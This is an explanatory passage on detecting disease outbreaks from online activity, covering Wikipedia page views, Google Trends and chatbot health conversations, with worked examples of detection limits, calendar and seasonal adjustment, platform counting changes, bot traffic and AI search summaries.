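Suppose Wikipedia's audience doubles and patients' families become twice as likely to use it. The article now has 61,600 views a week, and each case produces 100 views. With random variation only, the detection limit falls from 7 cases to 5. With 10% variation, the limit stays at 123 cases because the noise doubles along with the signal, but it rises to 246 if the extra readers are merely curious and each case still produces 50 views.

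### Narrowing the series

When shared interest causes most of the noise, the detection limit depends on the ratio of background to traces per case. Removing a larger share of the background than of the traces therefore lowers the limit.

Counting views by region can lower the number of cases needed to detect an outbreak. If the rabies readers were spread evenly across 50 regions, each region would have 616 views a week. Random variation would contribute a standard deviation of about 25 views and the 10% swing would contribute 62, for a combined 66. At 50 views per case, the limit for an outbreak in one region would fall from 123 cases to about 3. This requires a platform that records where readers are, and small regional counts may fall below its privacy threshold. It also assumes that all the relatives who read about the case live in the region.

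An analyst who watches 50 regions with k = 2 will also get about one false alarm a week. Setting k to 3 cuts this to about one every 15 weeks but raises the limit to 4 cases. An analyst who already knows where the outbreak is can avoid the higher limit, but no longer needs the online series to discover the outbreak.

Someone who searches for the symptoms of rabies after a bat bite is more likely to have been bitten than someone who searches for "rabies". Suppose this more specific query has 1% of the article's traffic, or 308 searches a week, and keeps a fifth of the traces from each case, or 10. With the same 10% swing plus random variation, the limit is about 7 cases. Losing four-fifths of the signal is worthwhile because the query also removes 99% of the background. An even narrower query would miss patients who use other words, and its count would be so small that random variation would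 dominate.

Averaging over m weeks divides independent noise by the square root of m. Over four weeks, the rabies limit falls from 123 cases a week to 61, but an outbreak must then total about 246 cases to reach it. A one-week outbreak of 150 cases would exceed the limit in weekly data but not in a four-week average, where it amounts to fewer than 38 cases a week. Averaging therefore suits a slow, sustained rise, though it delays the answer.

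Even a full year of data would not make the rabies cases detectable. If variation were only random, the annual total of 1.6 million would have a standard deviation of about 1,265, and it would take 51 cases to shift the total by two standard deviations. The real limit is higher because shared interest adds more variation.

The square-root rule also overstates the gain when one week's noise resembles the next. If neighbouring weeks have a correlation of 0.5, and the correlation halves with each additional week between them, twelve weeks carry about as much information as four independent ones. *Fluctuations and Pseudo Long Range Dependence in Network Flows* (2008) describes a related limit in network traffic. As the sampling window gets longer, the standard deviation comes closer to being proportional to the average, because random variation cancels out while the effects of outside influences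 remain.

Averaging does not reduce systematic noise that lasts as long as the averaging period. If a television series sends 2,000 extra readers a week to the article for three months, the twelve-week average also rises by 2,000. At 50 views per case, the analyst would overestimate the number of cases by 40 a week.

*Wikipedia Page View Reflects Web Search Trend* (2015) shows both effects in real data. For subjects with more than 1,000 Wikipedia views a day, the average correlation between page views and web searches was 0.57 in daily counts and 0.72 in monthly ones. Averaging removed some of the noise peculiar to each platform. But the two series share public interest in subjects such as the actress Anne Hathaway, one of the paper's examples. Monthly averages make that interest easier to see, so they do little to help remove it.

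### Chatbot conversations

Conversations with chatbots could also improve the ratio, because people often explain why they are asking. Someone who asks about loss of smell may mention that they lost theirs yesterday, which a search query rarely reveals. The volume is also large. Columbia University's *Paging 'Dr. ChatGPT'* cites OpenAI's January 2026 figure that more than 40 million people a day use ChatGPT for health questions.

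Most of these conversations are still background. Costa-Gomes and colleagues classified over 500,000 health conversations with Copilot from January 2026. Nearly one in five concerned personal symptoms or conditions, while over 40% sought general information. *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* covers 15,555 ChatGPT health conversations from four countries in the Global South. General information was the most common purpose in each country, and questions about symptoms and conditions made up roughly another third. The Copilot team cautions that some questions classified as general are actually personal. For example, the classifier labels a question about the side effects of metformin, a diabetes drug, as general, though the person asking may be taking it. Personal questions were more common on phones and in the evening, so counting only phone or evening conversations might raise the signal's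 share.

Outside researchers cannot do this with Copilot, because Microsoft keeps the conversations on its own systems. The public collections are much smaller. *What's Up, Doc?* (Paruchuri, Aziz and colleagues, 2025) filtered large public datasets of chatbot conversations down to about 11,000 on health, covering 21 medical specialties.

In a project for a hackathon on biological risks, Tufte tested whether a public collection, WildChat, could support surveillance. WildChat holds 3.2 million dated conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Tufte kept the 581,600 that came from the United States and opened with a message in English, then searched them for about 50 terms related to respiratory symptoms. A language model checked the 14,652 matches for people reporting their own illness and flagged 242. Tufte read a random 50 of these and found two genuine reports of a current illness. Most of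 the rest were fiction, role-play or instructions for other software. At that rate, the 242 contain about 10 genuine reports, or 0.2 a week.

The estimate rests on only two genuine reports in a sample of 50, so the true total among the 242 could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to about 30. Tufte did not measure how many genuine reports the filters missed, so the collection may hold more. Even so, an outbreak would be hard to detect. The roughly 230 false positives average about four a week, with a random standard deviation of two, so an outbreak would have to add four flagged genuine reports in a week to stand out. That is 20 times the estimated average for all respiratory illness combined.

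This public collection, whose users were mostly technical people writing code or fiction, therefore contains too few first-person illness reports, but the companies hold many more. About 22% of the Copilot conversations came from the United States, so if Americans ask personal questions as often as everyone else, the sample alone contains around 5,000 American personal questions a week. Tufte proposes that companies publish weekly counts of people reporting respiratory illness in each state, with noise added to protect privacy.

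Such counts might work well for influenza. For rabies, they would exclude many curious readers, but there would still be only two patients a year.

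## Removing weekly, holiday and seasonal patterns

Part of the variation in readership assumed in the rabies calculation would follow the calendar and so be predictable. Page views drop on Saturdays and public holidays, and for some subjects they rise every winter. Removing these patterns lowers σ, so fewer cases are enough to stand out.

### The working week

Gabarron, Lau and Wynn (2015), in *Is There a Weekly Pattern for Health Searches on Wikipedia*, counted daily views of ten Norwegian articles over 911 days. Eight were about health, and two, on a footballer and a pop singer, were for comparison. Every article had its fewest views on Saturdays. The table gives average daily views for six of the articles.

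| Article | Busiest day | Saturday | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Influenza | 59.8 (Wednesday) | 34.7 | 42% |
| HIV | 106.1 (Tuesday) | 55.0 | 48% |
| Diabetes | 136.8 (Tuesday) | 58.6 | 57% |
| Menopause | 48.4 (Monday) | 33.9 | 30% |
| Lionel Messi | 228.1 (Wednesday) | 124.1 | 46% |
| Justin Bieber | 408.7 (Tuesday) | 244.0 | 40% |

Health searches rise early in the week, more likely because many people look things up at work or school than because, as earlier researchers suggested, they regret an unhealthy weekend or want a fresh start. People also read more about Lionel Messi on those days, which regret or a fresh start can hardly explain. *Navigating Knowledge* (2025) reports that Wikipedia's desktop traffic dips at noon and again at six in the evening, when people have lunch and go home.

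This cycle matters most when cases are few. The English rabies article had about 4,400 views on an average day in 2013. If its readership also fell by 40% on Saturdays, it would lose about 1,750 views. Even if each case generated 50 views, which is a generous assumption, it would take 35 cases that day to make up the loss. With influenza, the epidemic itself causes the largest change. The share of American clinic visits for flu-like illness rises from 1–2% in summer to 7–8% in a severe season, according to *Estimating influenza incidence using search query deceptiveness and generalized ridge regression* (Priedhorsky, Daughton and colleagues, 2019).

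Dividing an article's views by all Wikipedia traffic does not reliably remove the weekly cycle. Generous and colleagues did this, and their Ebola series still rose in midweek. Some terms have the opposite pattern. *Weekly, Seasonal, and Geographic Patterns in Health Contemplations About Sundown Syndrome* reports that Google searches for sundown syndrome, late-day confusion in some people with dementia, were 10.9% higher on Sundays. An analyst therefore has to measure the weekly pattern separately for each term.

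### Outbreak news at weekends and holidays

News reports of outbreaks have a weekly cycle too. *Quantifying the effect of media limitations on outbreak data* (Scales, Zelenev and Brownstein, 2013) analysed English-language alerts from HealthMap, a system that collects such reports from the web. The alerts ran from June 2008 to May 2011 and came through the news aggregators Google News and Moreover. The table compares days of the week with Tuesday, and holiday weeks with an average week.

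| Period | Google News | Moreover |
|---|---|---|
| Monday | −14.7% | −9.2% |
| Saturday | −58.3% | −39.8% |
| Sunday | −65.9% | −46.6% |
| Christmas and New Year | −27.4% | −19.7% (not significant) |
| Thanksgiving | −33.6% | −41.1% |
| Memorial Day | +16.2% (not significant) | −36.2% |

The day of the week alone accounted for about a third of the variation in daily alerts from the Google News feed. If an outbreak doubled the number of alerts on a Sunday, the count would still be lower than on a normal Tuesday.

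The Memorial Day result is probably a coincidence. Memorial Day is an American holiday, so a real effect would be expected in the Google News feed, which American sources dominated, but alerts did not drop there. The team tested 15 holidays in each feed, so one or two would probably look significant by chance. The drop at Thanksgiving is more convincing because it appears in both feeds.

Scales and colleagues suspected that newsrooms have fewer staff at weekends, but they could not rule out that health officials give journalists less information on those days. Reporting did not catch up on Mondays, so some weekend reports may never appear, and no later adjustment could recover them.

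They also tested whether a large outbreak crowds out coverage of other diseases. In the Google News feed, a 50% increase in influenza alerts was followed by a 4% fall in other alerts the next week. The Moreover feed showed a similar pattern, but the statistical tests were unreliable because its influenza series had no stable average. Cholera, avian influenza and foodborne illness had no detectable effect in either feed.

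The 4% effect is small compared with that of an ordinary weekend, but influenza coverage rose by far more than 50% during the 2009 pandemic. If the same relationship held for a tenfold rise in coverage, alerts about other diseases would fall by about 17%. Calendar adjustments cannot correct this because pandemics don't occur on fixed dates.

### Official counts follow the calendar too

A dip in the official figures can also be misleading. In *Using web search queries to monitor influenza-like illness*, Schneider, van Gool and colleagues (2020) studied the 2017/18 Dutch influenza season using weekly reports from 40 general practices. The epidemic began in week 50, but reported illness dropped in the last week of December and the first week of January before rising to its peaks. The team thought this was probably because patients put off visits over the holidays or doctors worked shorter hours,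 not because fewer people had flu.

They suggested that their model based on Google searches could have filled this gap. This is plausible, but they had no independent measure of infections for those two weeks, and closed schools and offices might really have slowed the spread.

In the United States, the same holidays push the official figure up. The Dutch figure is the number of flu patients per 10,000 people, whereas the American one is the percentage of all clinic visits that are for flu. *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* attributes the American rise to patients who postpone visits for less serious problems. If a clinic sees 5 flu patients among 100, and 40 of the others stay away over Christmas, the share rises from 5% to 8.3% although the number of flu patients is the same.

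Daily counts also have weekly cycles. *Comparing and Integrating US COVID-19 Data from Multiple Sources* (2020) found a clear seven-day cycle in reported cases in 22 states and in reported deaths in 27.

### How a shared calendar creates correlation

Two series that both fall at weekends will correlate even if they have nothing else in common. In the Norwegian data, the day-of-the-week averages for influenza and Lionel Messi have a correlation of 0.97. Individual days would correlate less closely, because a flu epidemic raises one series and a big match raises the other. But an analyst who compared daily page views with daily case reports could easily mistake a shared weekly pattern for evidence that page views track the disease.

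Shared weekly patterns also affect comparisons between searches and news. *Cancer Internet Search Activity on a Major Search Engine, United States 2001-2003* found that, for each of the five cancers with the most Yahoo searches, both searches and news reports were more frequent from Monday to Friday. Some of the correlation between them would therefore exist even if nobody who searched had read the news.

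### Three ways to adjust for the day of the week

Adding daily counts into weekly totals removes the weekly cycle, and this is enough when nobody would act on the figures more than once a week. But a rise on Monday does not show until the week ends. Analysts who need daily figures have three common options.

**Day-of-week factors** compare each day of the week with an average day. Buckingham-Jeffery, Morbey and colleagues (2017), in *Correcting for day of the week and public holiday effects*, calculated them for visits to English family doctors. Using only the weeks without public holidays in one year, they calculated each day's share of the week's visits, averaged it across weeks, and multiplied it by five, the number of working days. People read Wikipedia every day, so the multiplier for page views is seven. If Saturday usually has 8.6% of the week's views, its factor is 0.60, and dividing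 a Saturday count by 0.60 adjusts it to the level of an average day.

Using shares instead of raw averages keeps the flu season from distorting the day-of-week factors, because a winter epidemic raises every day of the week together. The quiet weeks used to calculate the factors should come from before the outbreak, or the outbreak will be counted as part of the normal pattern.

A seven-day average always contains one of each weekday, so the weekly cycle cancels out. Another method is to subtract the count from the same weekday a week earlier, such as last Saturday's count from this Saturday's.

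Suppose an article gets about 100 views a day, and an outbreak starts on the Saturday of the second week, adding 30 views a day. Each day's seven-day average covers that day and the six before it.

| Day | Factor | Week 1 views | Week 2 views | Week 2 views ÷ factor | Seven-day average | Change from a week earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1.15 | 112 | 117 | 102 | 101 | +5 |
| Tuesday | 1.20 | 123 | 118 | 98 | 100 | −5 |
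| Wednesday | 1.20 | 118 | 122 | 102 | 101 | +4 |
| Thursday | 1.15 | 117 | 113 | 98 | 100 | −4 |
| Friday | 0.95 | 94 | 96 | 101 | 100 | +2 |
| Saturday | 0.60 | 62 | 90 | 150 | 104 | +28 |
| Sunday | 0.75 | 74 | 105 | 140 | 109 | +31 |

In the raw counts, the day the outbreak starts has the fewest views of the second week. Dividing each count by its day's factor reveals the rise that same day but exaggerates it, because 30 extra views become 30 ÷ 0.60 = 50. Random variation on Saturdays grows in the same proportion. An analyst who wants the number of extra views can instead subtract the expected count, which is 100 × 0.60 = 60 on a Saturday.

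The seven-day average reaches only 104 on the first day. If the extra views continue, it doesn't reach 130 until the following Friday, and it stays too high for six days after the outbreak ends. A one-day spike of 70 views would look like a week of 10 extra views a day. Centring the average on the middle day fixes the timing but requires three more days of data.

Comparing each day with the same day a week earlier reveals a change immediately and doesn't require a long history. However, it combines the random variation of two days, which makes the noise about 40% larger. It also shows only changes, so by the second Saturday of the outbreak the difference would be close to zero, even though the extra readers would still be there.

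For a small outbreak, factors are usually the best choice if the analyst has enough quiet weeks to estimate them. Lyu, Turcan and Wilder (2025), in *Combining digital data streams and epidemic networks for real time outbreak detection*, warn that moving averages often perform poorly on the newest data in a series, where a new outbreak appears. Their own method estimates growth within a recent window. When they replaced it with a moving average, they detected far fewer American COVID-19 waves.

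The choice of weekly adjustment matters less when most of the count comes from actual cases. *A primer on inference and prediction with epidemic renewal models* (2025) compared three models of reported cases, which, unlike online activity, are not inflated by curious readers. One model estimated seven day-of-week factors, another used totals over longer periods, and the third ignored the weekly cycle. All three gave similar estimates of how fast the disease was spreading, though those from the model with day-of-week factors were slightly less uncertain in some periods.

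### Holidays need their own factors

A seven-day average does not remove the effect of a public holiday, because the holiday does not recur every week. English family doctors see almost no patients on a public holiday and are unusually busy on the next working day. Buckingham-Jeffery and colleagues therefore adjusted each holiday using the factor for a Sunday, and the next working day using the factor for a Monday.

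They tested this on four weeks of invented data with a holiday but no change in illness. The seven-day average dipped for a week, while their method produced a flat line. That was almost guaranteed, since they had built the data with the same holiday pattern that their method used. The result for real asthma visits is more useful, because one week after a Monday holiday the seven-day average appeared to rise although the underlying number of visits did not.

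Their rule should not be applied directly to page views. The Norwegian HIV article averaged 56 views on public holidays, about the same as on Saturdays. It averaged 81 on the day after a holiday, compared with 102 on a normal Monday. Patients who find the surgery closed come back the next day, but readers do not seem to put off looking up HIV in the same way. Gabarron and colleagues had only 18 days that followed holidays, too few to estimate a reliable factor for most articles. For influenza, the 95% confidence interval for those days ran from below zero to 184.5 views. When the data include so few holidays, excluding them is often better than adjusting them.

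### Basketball and influenza

Annual cycles cause the same kind of coincidence over a longer period. *Seasonal Web Search Query Selection for Influenza-Like Illness (ILI) Estimation* (Hansen, Mølbak and colleagues, 2017) examined the 100 Google queries that best matched American flu activity from June 2004 to March 2009. Only 21 were related to flu. The others included "high school basketball", "snow goose" and dozens of queries about baseball's spring training. These unrelated queries follow the time of year, so they fail to track flu if it arrives out of season or the sports calendar changes.

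In spring 2009, a new influenza virus arrived out of season. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, found that the original Google model's correlation with official figures fell from 0.906 before the pandemic to 0.290 from late March to early August. Many of the model's searches were about bronchitis, pneumonia and other illnesses that had accompanied flu in earlier winters, and people searched for them less than expected in 2009.

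Cook and colleagues could not separate the effect of the season from the effects of the new virus or of changes in who saw a doctor. An updated model reached 0.945 for the same months, but only after Google had trained it on data from those months.

The usual remedy is to estimate a normal year and subtract it. An analyst can average the same week across several years, or fit a smooth annual curve:

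expected value = β₀ + β₁t + β₂ sin(2πt/52) + β₃ cos(2πt/52)

Here t is the week number, β₁ allows for a steady long-term change, and the sine and cosine terms together make one wave a year. The residual is what remains after subtraction, and it shows whether this January is unusual for a January. When Hansen and colleagues subtracted the average year from the flu figures and ranked the same 100 queries by how well they matched the residual, 19 of the top 21 were about flu.

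### What is lost with the season

Removing the seasonal pattern can also remove real signal, because influenza is seasonal. Thousands of people search for flu every January because they have it. If every winter were identical, subtracting the average year would leave nothing, even if searches had tracked illness perfectly.

Hansen and colleagues compared queries that matched the normal seasonal flu curve with queries that matched the residual left after removing that curve. When the model used searches alone, queries that matched the residual gave the smallest error. When the model also included past flu figures, queries that matched the seasonal curve did best, with a typical error of 0.280, compared with about 0.31 for queries that matched the residual and 0.333 for past figures alone. Only three of the five queries in the best model concerned flu, and the team could not fully explain this.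 They warned that such a model would probably fail in a year when flu did not follow its usual pattern.

One compromise is to remove the seasonal pattern when choosing search terms and add it back in the final estimate. Tran and Sakuma (2019), in *Seasonal-adjustment Based Feature Selection Method for Predicting Epidemic*, split both case counts and Yahoo Japan searches into a long-term trend, a repeating seasonal pattern and an irregular remainder. They used searches to predict the trend and the remainder, but took the seasonal pattern from past case counts. This gave more accurate estimates than competing methods for seven of ten diseases. All ten were common in Japan, and the method relies on next year's season resembling earlier ones. Other researchers keep coincidental search terms in the model but give them less weight.

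Rare diseases often lack the history needed to estimate a seasonal pattern. Suppose an outbreak adds 40 views to one week in a four-year series. The average for that week of the year rises by 10, so subtracting it leaves only 30 of the 40 extra views and creates a false dip of 10 in each of the other three years. The analyst can avoid this by leaving the outbreak year out of the average, but then has only three years of data for estimating the seasonal pattern.

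For a disease with few cases, much of the annual cycle in online activity may come from students. *Confounding Effect of Undergraduate Semester–Driven “Academic” Internet Searches* warns that university terms can create an apparent disease season in Google data. It proposes a Fourier filter, which separates a series into regular cycles so that an analyst can remove those that match the academic year. If the disease tends to occur during term, the filter may remove some of its signal too. Comparing the series with views of an unrelated article that students also read can help show how much of the cycle comes from coursework.

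## Checking how the platform counts

Removing weekly and seasonal patterns helps only if a count of 100 means the same thing this year as it did last year. Google and Wikimedia have both changed their counting methods several times, and such a change can look like a rise or fall in public interest. Both also hide or alter small numbers, which may be all that a rare disease produces.

### What a Google Trends figure measures

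Google Trends, Google's public tool for search data, reports a term's share of searches, not how many people searched for it. Google takes a sample of all searches, counts those that match the term, and divides by the total for the same place and period. It then rescales the series from 0 to 100. According to a lesson from the Google News Initiative, it does this by dividing each point by the highest one, which becomes 100.

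Because the figure is a share, it can change even when interest in the disease stays the same. If 1,000 people search for flu each week while all searches grow from 10 million to 12.5 million, the share falls by 20%. Google also removes repeated searches by the same person over a short period, so one person searching all evening has less influence on the figure.

Google Trends data are less detailed for longer periods. According to *Utilizing Dynamic Time Warping for Pandemic Surveillance* (2025), Trends gives daily figures for periods of up to nine months, weekly figures for up to about five years, and monthly figures beyond that.

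### How one news story erases the detail

Suppose a news story raises searches for a disease to 50 times their usual level for one week. Trends scales that week to 100, so an ordinary week becomes 2. The table shows how rounding to whole numbers affects smaller changes.

| Searches compared with an ordinary week | Figure if the download leaves out the news week | Figure if it includes the news week |
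|---|---|---|
| 20% fewer | 62 | 2 |
| The same | 77 | 2 |
| 20% more | 92 | 2 |
| 30% more | 100 | 3 |
| 50 times as many | – | 100 |

Some platforms set the busiest week to 100 and round every other week to a whole number. Suppose a week of heavy news coverage sets the peak and an ordinary week scores 2. A 20% rise to 2.4 still appears as 2, while a 30% rise to 2.6 appears as 3, which looks like a 50% rise. If the news week had 250 times the activity of an ordinary week, the ordinary week would score only 0.4, which rounds to 0.

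The remedy is to download the ordinary weeks separately. Each download has its own scale, so joining them into one series requires weeks that appear in both. If a week reads 80 in one download and 40 in the other, doubling the second puts them on the same scale. The shared weeks need high figures in both downloads, since a rounded reading of 2 could represent anything from 1.5 to 2.5. Separate downloads don't help when the news spike and the outbreak fall in the same week.

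Researchers can also request data from Google's Health Trends service, which Priedhorsky and colleagues used for their 2019 influenza study. It reports the probability that a search session includes a given term, multiplied by 10 million, so a spike in one week leaves the other weeks' figures unchanged. Google's lists of currently trending searches are much less precise because they give volumes only in broad bands (*GoogleTrendArchive*, 2026).

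### What a zero means

Google reports zero when too few people search for a term, and does not disclose the threshold. A zero can therefore mean a few searches or none. If the threshold were 50 searches a week, a rise from 5 to 45 would not show, while a rise from 49 to 51 would look like a burst of interest.

Google also adds small random fluctuations to protect privacy. It warns that these are most noticeable for terms with little or no search interest, and that isolated spikes for such terms are not evidence that anyone searched. If a series for a rare disease stays at zero for months and then jumps once, the jump could be only this added noise rather than an early warning.

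Analysts usually drop terms with too many zeros. Priedhorsky and colleagues removed any search with a value of zero in more than two-thirds of their 261 weeks. That left 457 of 573 exact phrases (80%) and 349 of 363 topics (96%). Google groups different searches about the same subject into a topic, so a topic tends to have more volume than any one phrase. Researchers studying an Ebola outbreak in the DRC also had to drop search terms for lack of volume.

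An exclusion rule designed for influenza can be wrong for a rare disease. Suppose people search for a term only during a ten-week outbreak in a five-year series. The term would read zero in 96% of weeks, so the two-thirds rule would remove it, even though the searches coincided exactly with the outbreak. An analyst could keep such a term as a possible alarm, but could not use it to estimate case numbers below the threshold.

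### Comparing repeat downloads

Two people who download the same series on different days will get different figures, because Google draws a new sample of searches. If the sample contains k searches for a term, the typical sampling error is about 1/√k of the figure. With 400 matching searches the error is 5%, and with 4 it is 50%.

Sampling error adds to the ordinary variation in public interest. If interest varies by 10% from week to week and sampling error is 50%, the combined variation is √(0.10² + 0.50²), or 51%. The detection limit, the number of cases needed to stand out, is then about five times what it would be without sampling error.

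Google does not publish k, but an analyst can measure the sampling error directly:

1. Download the same terms, place and dates on several different days. Google stores results until midnight UTC, so repeating a download on the same day returns identical figures.
2. Calculate how much each week's figure varies between downloads, and compare that with the rise an outbreak should cause.
3. Count the zeros in each download.
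4. Choose the exclusion rule before checking which terms match the case counts, and save every download with its date.

Averaging downloads also reduces the sampling error. Twenty-five downloads would cut a 50% error to 10%, but collecting them would take 25 days. That is usually too slow for following a current outbreak, though fine for studying a past one.

The saved copies are useful because Google can change its method without notice. Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025), in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing*, repeatedly downloaded figures for the same 161 flu-related terms in 52 American locations. The share of values that were zero rose from 64% on 11 February 2024 to 84% two weeks later and 87% by 21 April. The team suspected an update to Google's algorithm. Google had also announced changes to its data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022,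 and the team cite work by Myburgh showing that figures before and after January 2022 are not directly comparable.

### Repairing a sparse series

Djorno and colleagues also tested whether statistical processing could make such data useful again. They collected data on about 500 flu-related terms per location, for 28,580 series in total. They kept 814 series with few zeros, discarded those that were almost entirely zero, and sorted another 8,841 into 341 groups of series that rose and fell together.

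They then queried Google Trends for each group of terms at once, joining the terms with "+", which Trends treats as "or". In Tennessee, "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were zero in 96%, 63% and 86% of weeks, while the combined query was zero in 40%. When they instead added up the three series after downloading them, 60% of weeks were still zero, because Google had already removed the small counts. If the threshold were 50 searches, three terms with 30 searches each would all show as zero, but a combined query would count up to 90 searches.

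The next step was to smooth the noisier series. The team fitted a smoothing spline, a flexible curve f that minimises

Σ(xₜ − fₜ)² + λ∫(f″)² dt

The first part penalises distance from the data and the second penalises bends in the curve, so a larger λ gives a smoother line. They used only past weeks, since a forecaster has no future data. Finally, they removed long-term trends by subtracting a straight line or a curve, or by using week-to-week changes.

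They tested the result by forecasting US flu hospital admissions one week ahead, from October 2022 to April 2024. The baseline was an ARIMA model, which forecasts from recent values and errors. The table shows the mean squared error after adding search data, relative to the baseline.

| Search data added | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| None (baseline) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Unprocessed | 1.54 | 1.22 |
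| Combined | 0.51 | 0.90 |
| Combined and smoothed | 0.45 | 0.79 |
| Combined, smoothed and detrended | 0.42 | 0.76 |

Fully processing the search data reduced the forecast error by 58% nationally and 24% across the states, while unprocessed search data made the forecasts worse than using no search data. These percentages are reductions in squared error, which makes the improvement look larger. After taking square roots, the typical error fell by about 35% nationally and 13% for the states.

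The national result is also less certain than it looks, because it covers only 80 weekly forecasts and a t-test found no significant difference in average error (p = 0.37). A second test, which compares forecast accuracy over time, narrowly favoured the processed data (p = 0.044). The state results are more convincing, because forecasts improved in 88% of states. The test for the states was highly significant, but it treated 4,080 forecasts as independent even though flu tends to rise in many states at once.

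The model may have caused part of the harm from unprocessed data. The team allowed it up to 35 search series for each state but had only 104 weeks of data to fit them to. A model with that many noisy series can easily match past data by chance.

Combining search terms suits influenza, which has hundreds of related terms and many patients who use them. Combining searches for "rabies", "rabies symptoms" and "rabies vaccine" might lift the total above Google's threshold, but most of the added searches could still come from people who are merely curious.

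### When a Wikipedia article changes its title

Wikipedia's ordinary view counts have no privacy threshold, but they depend on which title a reader requests. Many titles are redirects, which show the text of another article. In the logs that Generous and colleagues used, someone who opened "Flu" saw the article "Influenza", but the view counted towards "Flu".

A changed article title caused the sudden shift in the Thai dengue data. In spring 2013, the team followed the link from the English dengue article to a Thai article that received several hundred views a day that June. When they followed the same link in March 2014, it led to an article that had apparently received almost no views in June 2013. No one on the team read Thai, and Google Translate rendered both titles as "dengue fever", so they did not notice the change at first.

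On 23 July 2013, Wikipedia editors reversed the redirect so that the old title pointed to the new one. Adding the two series together raised the model's r² from 0.55 to 0.65.

An analyst can look for this problem by plotting an article's views alongside those of its redirects. If one falls while another rises by about the same amount, readers have probably moved from one title to the other. Adding up the views for all the titles usually solves this, but an analyst may miss some redirects because Wikipedia does not keep a complete history of them.

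Gaps in the logs can also look like a loss of interest. Generous and colleagues had no data for 266 hours, or 0.8% of their study period, and counted those hours as zero. This hardly affects a three-year model, but the longest gap lasted 85 hours, which could halve the count for the week an outbreak starts.

### Small counts in Wikipedia's country data

Wikimedia adds random noise with a standard deviation of about 18 to its counts by country, then applies a privacy threshold, currently 90 views. Before those steps, according to Adeleye and colleagues, Wikimedia excludes articles with fewer than 150 views worldwide that day and counts only the first ten different articles opened on each device, ignoring repeat views.

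Because of the threshold and the noise, a missing entry does not mean zero views, and a published entry near 90 is probably too high. An article with 60 real views a day would pass the threshold on about one day in twenty, when the noise added at least 30. It would have 420 views a week, but the published data would usually show none, or a single day of 90 or more. The noise matters much less for larger counts, and at 1,000 views it is under 2% of the total.

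The country data also have breaks where the method changed. Until February 2017, an editor who previewed a change to an article added a view each time. Until February 2023, repeat views from the same device also counted. A nurse who opened the rabies article five times in a day would have added five views in 2022 but one in 2024. An analyst should fit separate models to the periods before and after each change, or at least test whether the relationship between views and cases stayed the same.

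### Automated traffic

Software also opens web pages. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that web crawlers, AI bots and other automated programs produced more than 88 billion Wikipedia views in 2025. People have averaged about 185 billion views a year over the past decade.

Wikimedia counts bot and human traffic separately, but bots that imitate human readers can be counted as people. Computing's *Wikipedia reports traffic drop, blames AI search and social media* describes a surge of apparently human traffic from Brazil in May 2025 that turned out to be bots. Wikimedia improved its detection and revised its figures back to April. The new figures showed that human traffic, which had seemed steady, had fallen by about 8% from a year earlier. If those bots had opened the articles on dengue, a model that used page views to track dengue in Brazil could have falsely indicated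 an epidemic.

Seets and colleagues looked for remaining bots by checking the share of each article's views that came from mobile devices. They excluded articles where the share was below 5% or above 95%, since human readers normally use both phones and computers. This catches only extreme cases. If half of an article's readers use phones, desktop bots would have to increase its traffic tenfold to push the mobile share down to 5%. For a single disease article, it is better to watch for sudden changes in the mobile share. Desktop bots that doubled the traffic would cut it from 50% to 25%, which should be easy to see.

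Some page views from people are also misleading. For example, Seets and colleagues left out the article on Cleopatra because Google's voice assistant had used it as a sample query, which inflated the article's views.

### AI answers that replace visits

Wikimedia attributes the 8% fall in human views to generative AI and to the AI summaries that search engines now show. Comparing one year with the next cannot prove this, because other habits changed too. *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* (2026) uses a stronger design. It compares monthly search traffic to English Wikipedia articles with traffic to their German or French versions, before and after Google introduced AI Overviews. A change in interest should affect both versions, while the summaries mainly affected English.

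*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) cites quasi-experimental evidence that exposure to Google's AI summaries reduced traffic to English Wikipedia articles by about 15%. The effect on searches that show a summary could be larger because, as *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic* explains, many readers of English Wikipedia live outside the United States, and Google showed summaries for only some queries.

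A 15% fall in views can ruin a model trained on older data. In the invented example from the start, an article had 1,000 background views a week and one in five patients opened it, so the analyst estimated cases by subtracting 1,000 from the count and multiplying by five. With 200 cases and no random variation, the count is 1,040. If all views fall by 15%, the count becomes 884 and the estimate is minus 580 cases. For the common disease with 20,000 cases, the count falls from 5,000 to 4,250 and the estimate is 16,250, about 19% too low.

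Dividing an article's views by all views of the same language edition corrects for a fall that affects every article equally. It does not help if AI summaries replace visits to health articles more often than visits to other articles. Google has also kept changing which queries trigger a summary, so a correction measured in one month may not hold in the next.

These summaries should affect Google Trends less, because a person who reads one has still made a search. Google also says it filters out searches that AI Overviews and AI Mode run internally.

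Researchers can refit an influenza model each season so that its weights reflect how people use the internet now. They can't do this for a disease whose last outbreak was in 2015, because they have no recent cases to fit the model to. They can measure how much the background has changed since then, but they would have to guess how many patients would still open the article.

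## Measuring how far the activity follows the news

Google searches in Russia for "чума" (plague) rose by about 2,800% during the week of 29 September to 5 October 2026. Meduza's *Google searches for ‘plague’ in Russia surge 2,800% after hospital quarantines* (2026) reports that the rise began with news about one patient and the quarantine of a hospital in Shelekhov, a city near Irkutsk in Siberia.

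The patient, a 28-year-old employee of the Irkutsk Anti-Plague Institute, died on the night of 1 to 2 October. According to Meduza's *Hospital in Russia’s Irkutsk region quarantined amid reports that a patient died* (2026), reports of the hospital's closure appeared on social media on the evening of 1 October, and the district mayor confirmed the quarantine the next day. Some newspapers were already treating plague as established, as in The Moscow Times' headline *Nearly 200 People Under Observation After Irkutsk Lab Worker Dies From Plague* (2026).

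On 4 October Rospotrebnadzor, the Russian public health agency, announced that the region had no plague cases. Tests on the dead woman had found no microorganisms connected with her work, according to Rossiyskaya Gazeta's *В Роспотребнадзоре заявили об отсутствии чумы в городах Иркутской области* (2026). On 8 October the regional governor said the illness was community-acquired pneumonia and ruled out a laboratory accident. Meduza's *Siberian governor announces ‘all-clear’ following death of Russian plague research institute employee* (2026) reports that specialists had by then finished monitoring all her contacts and found no health problems.

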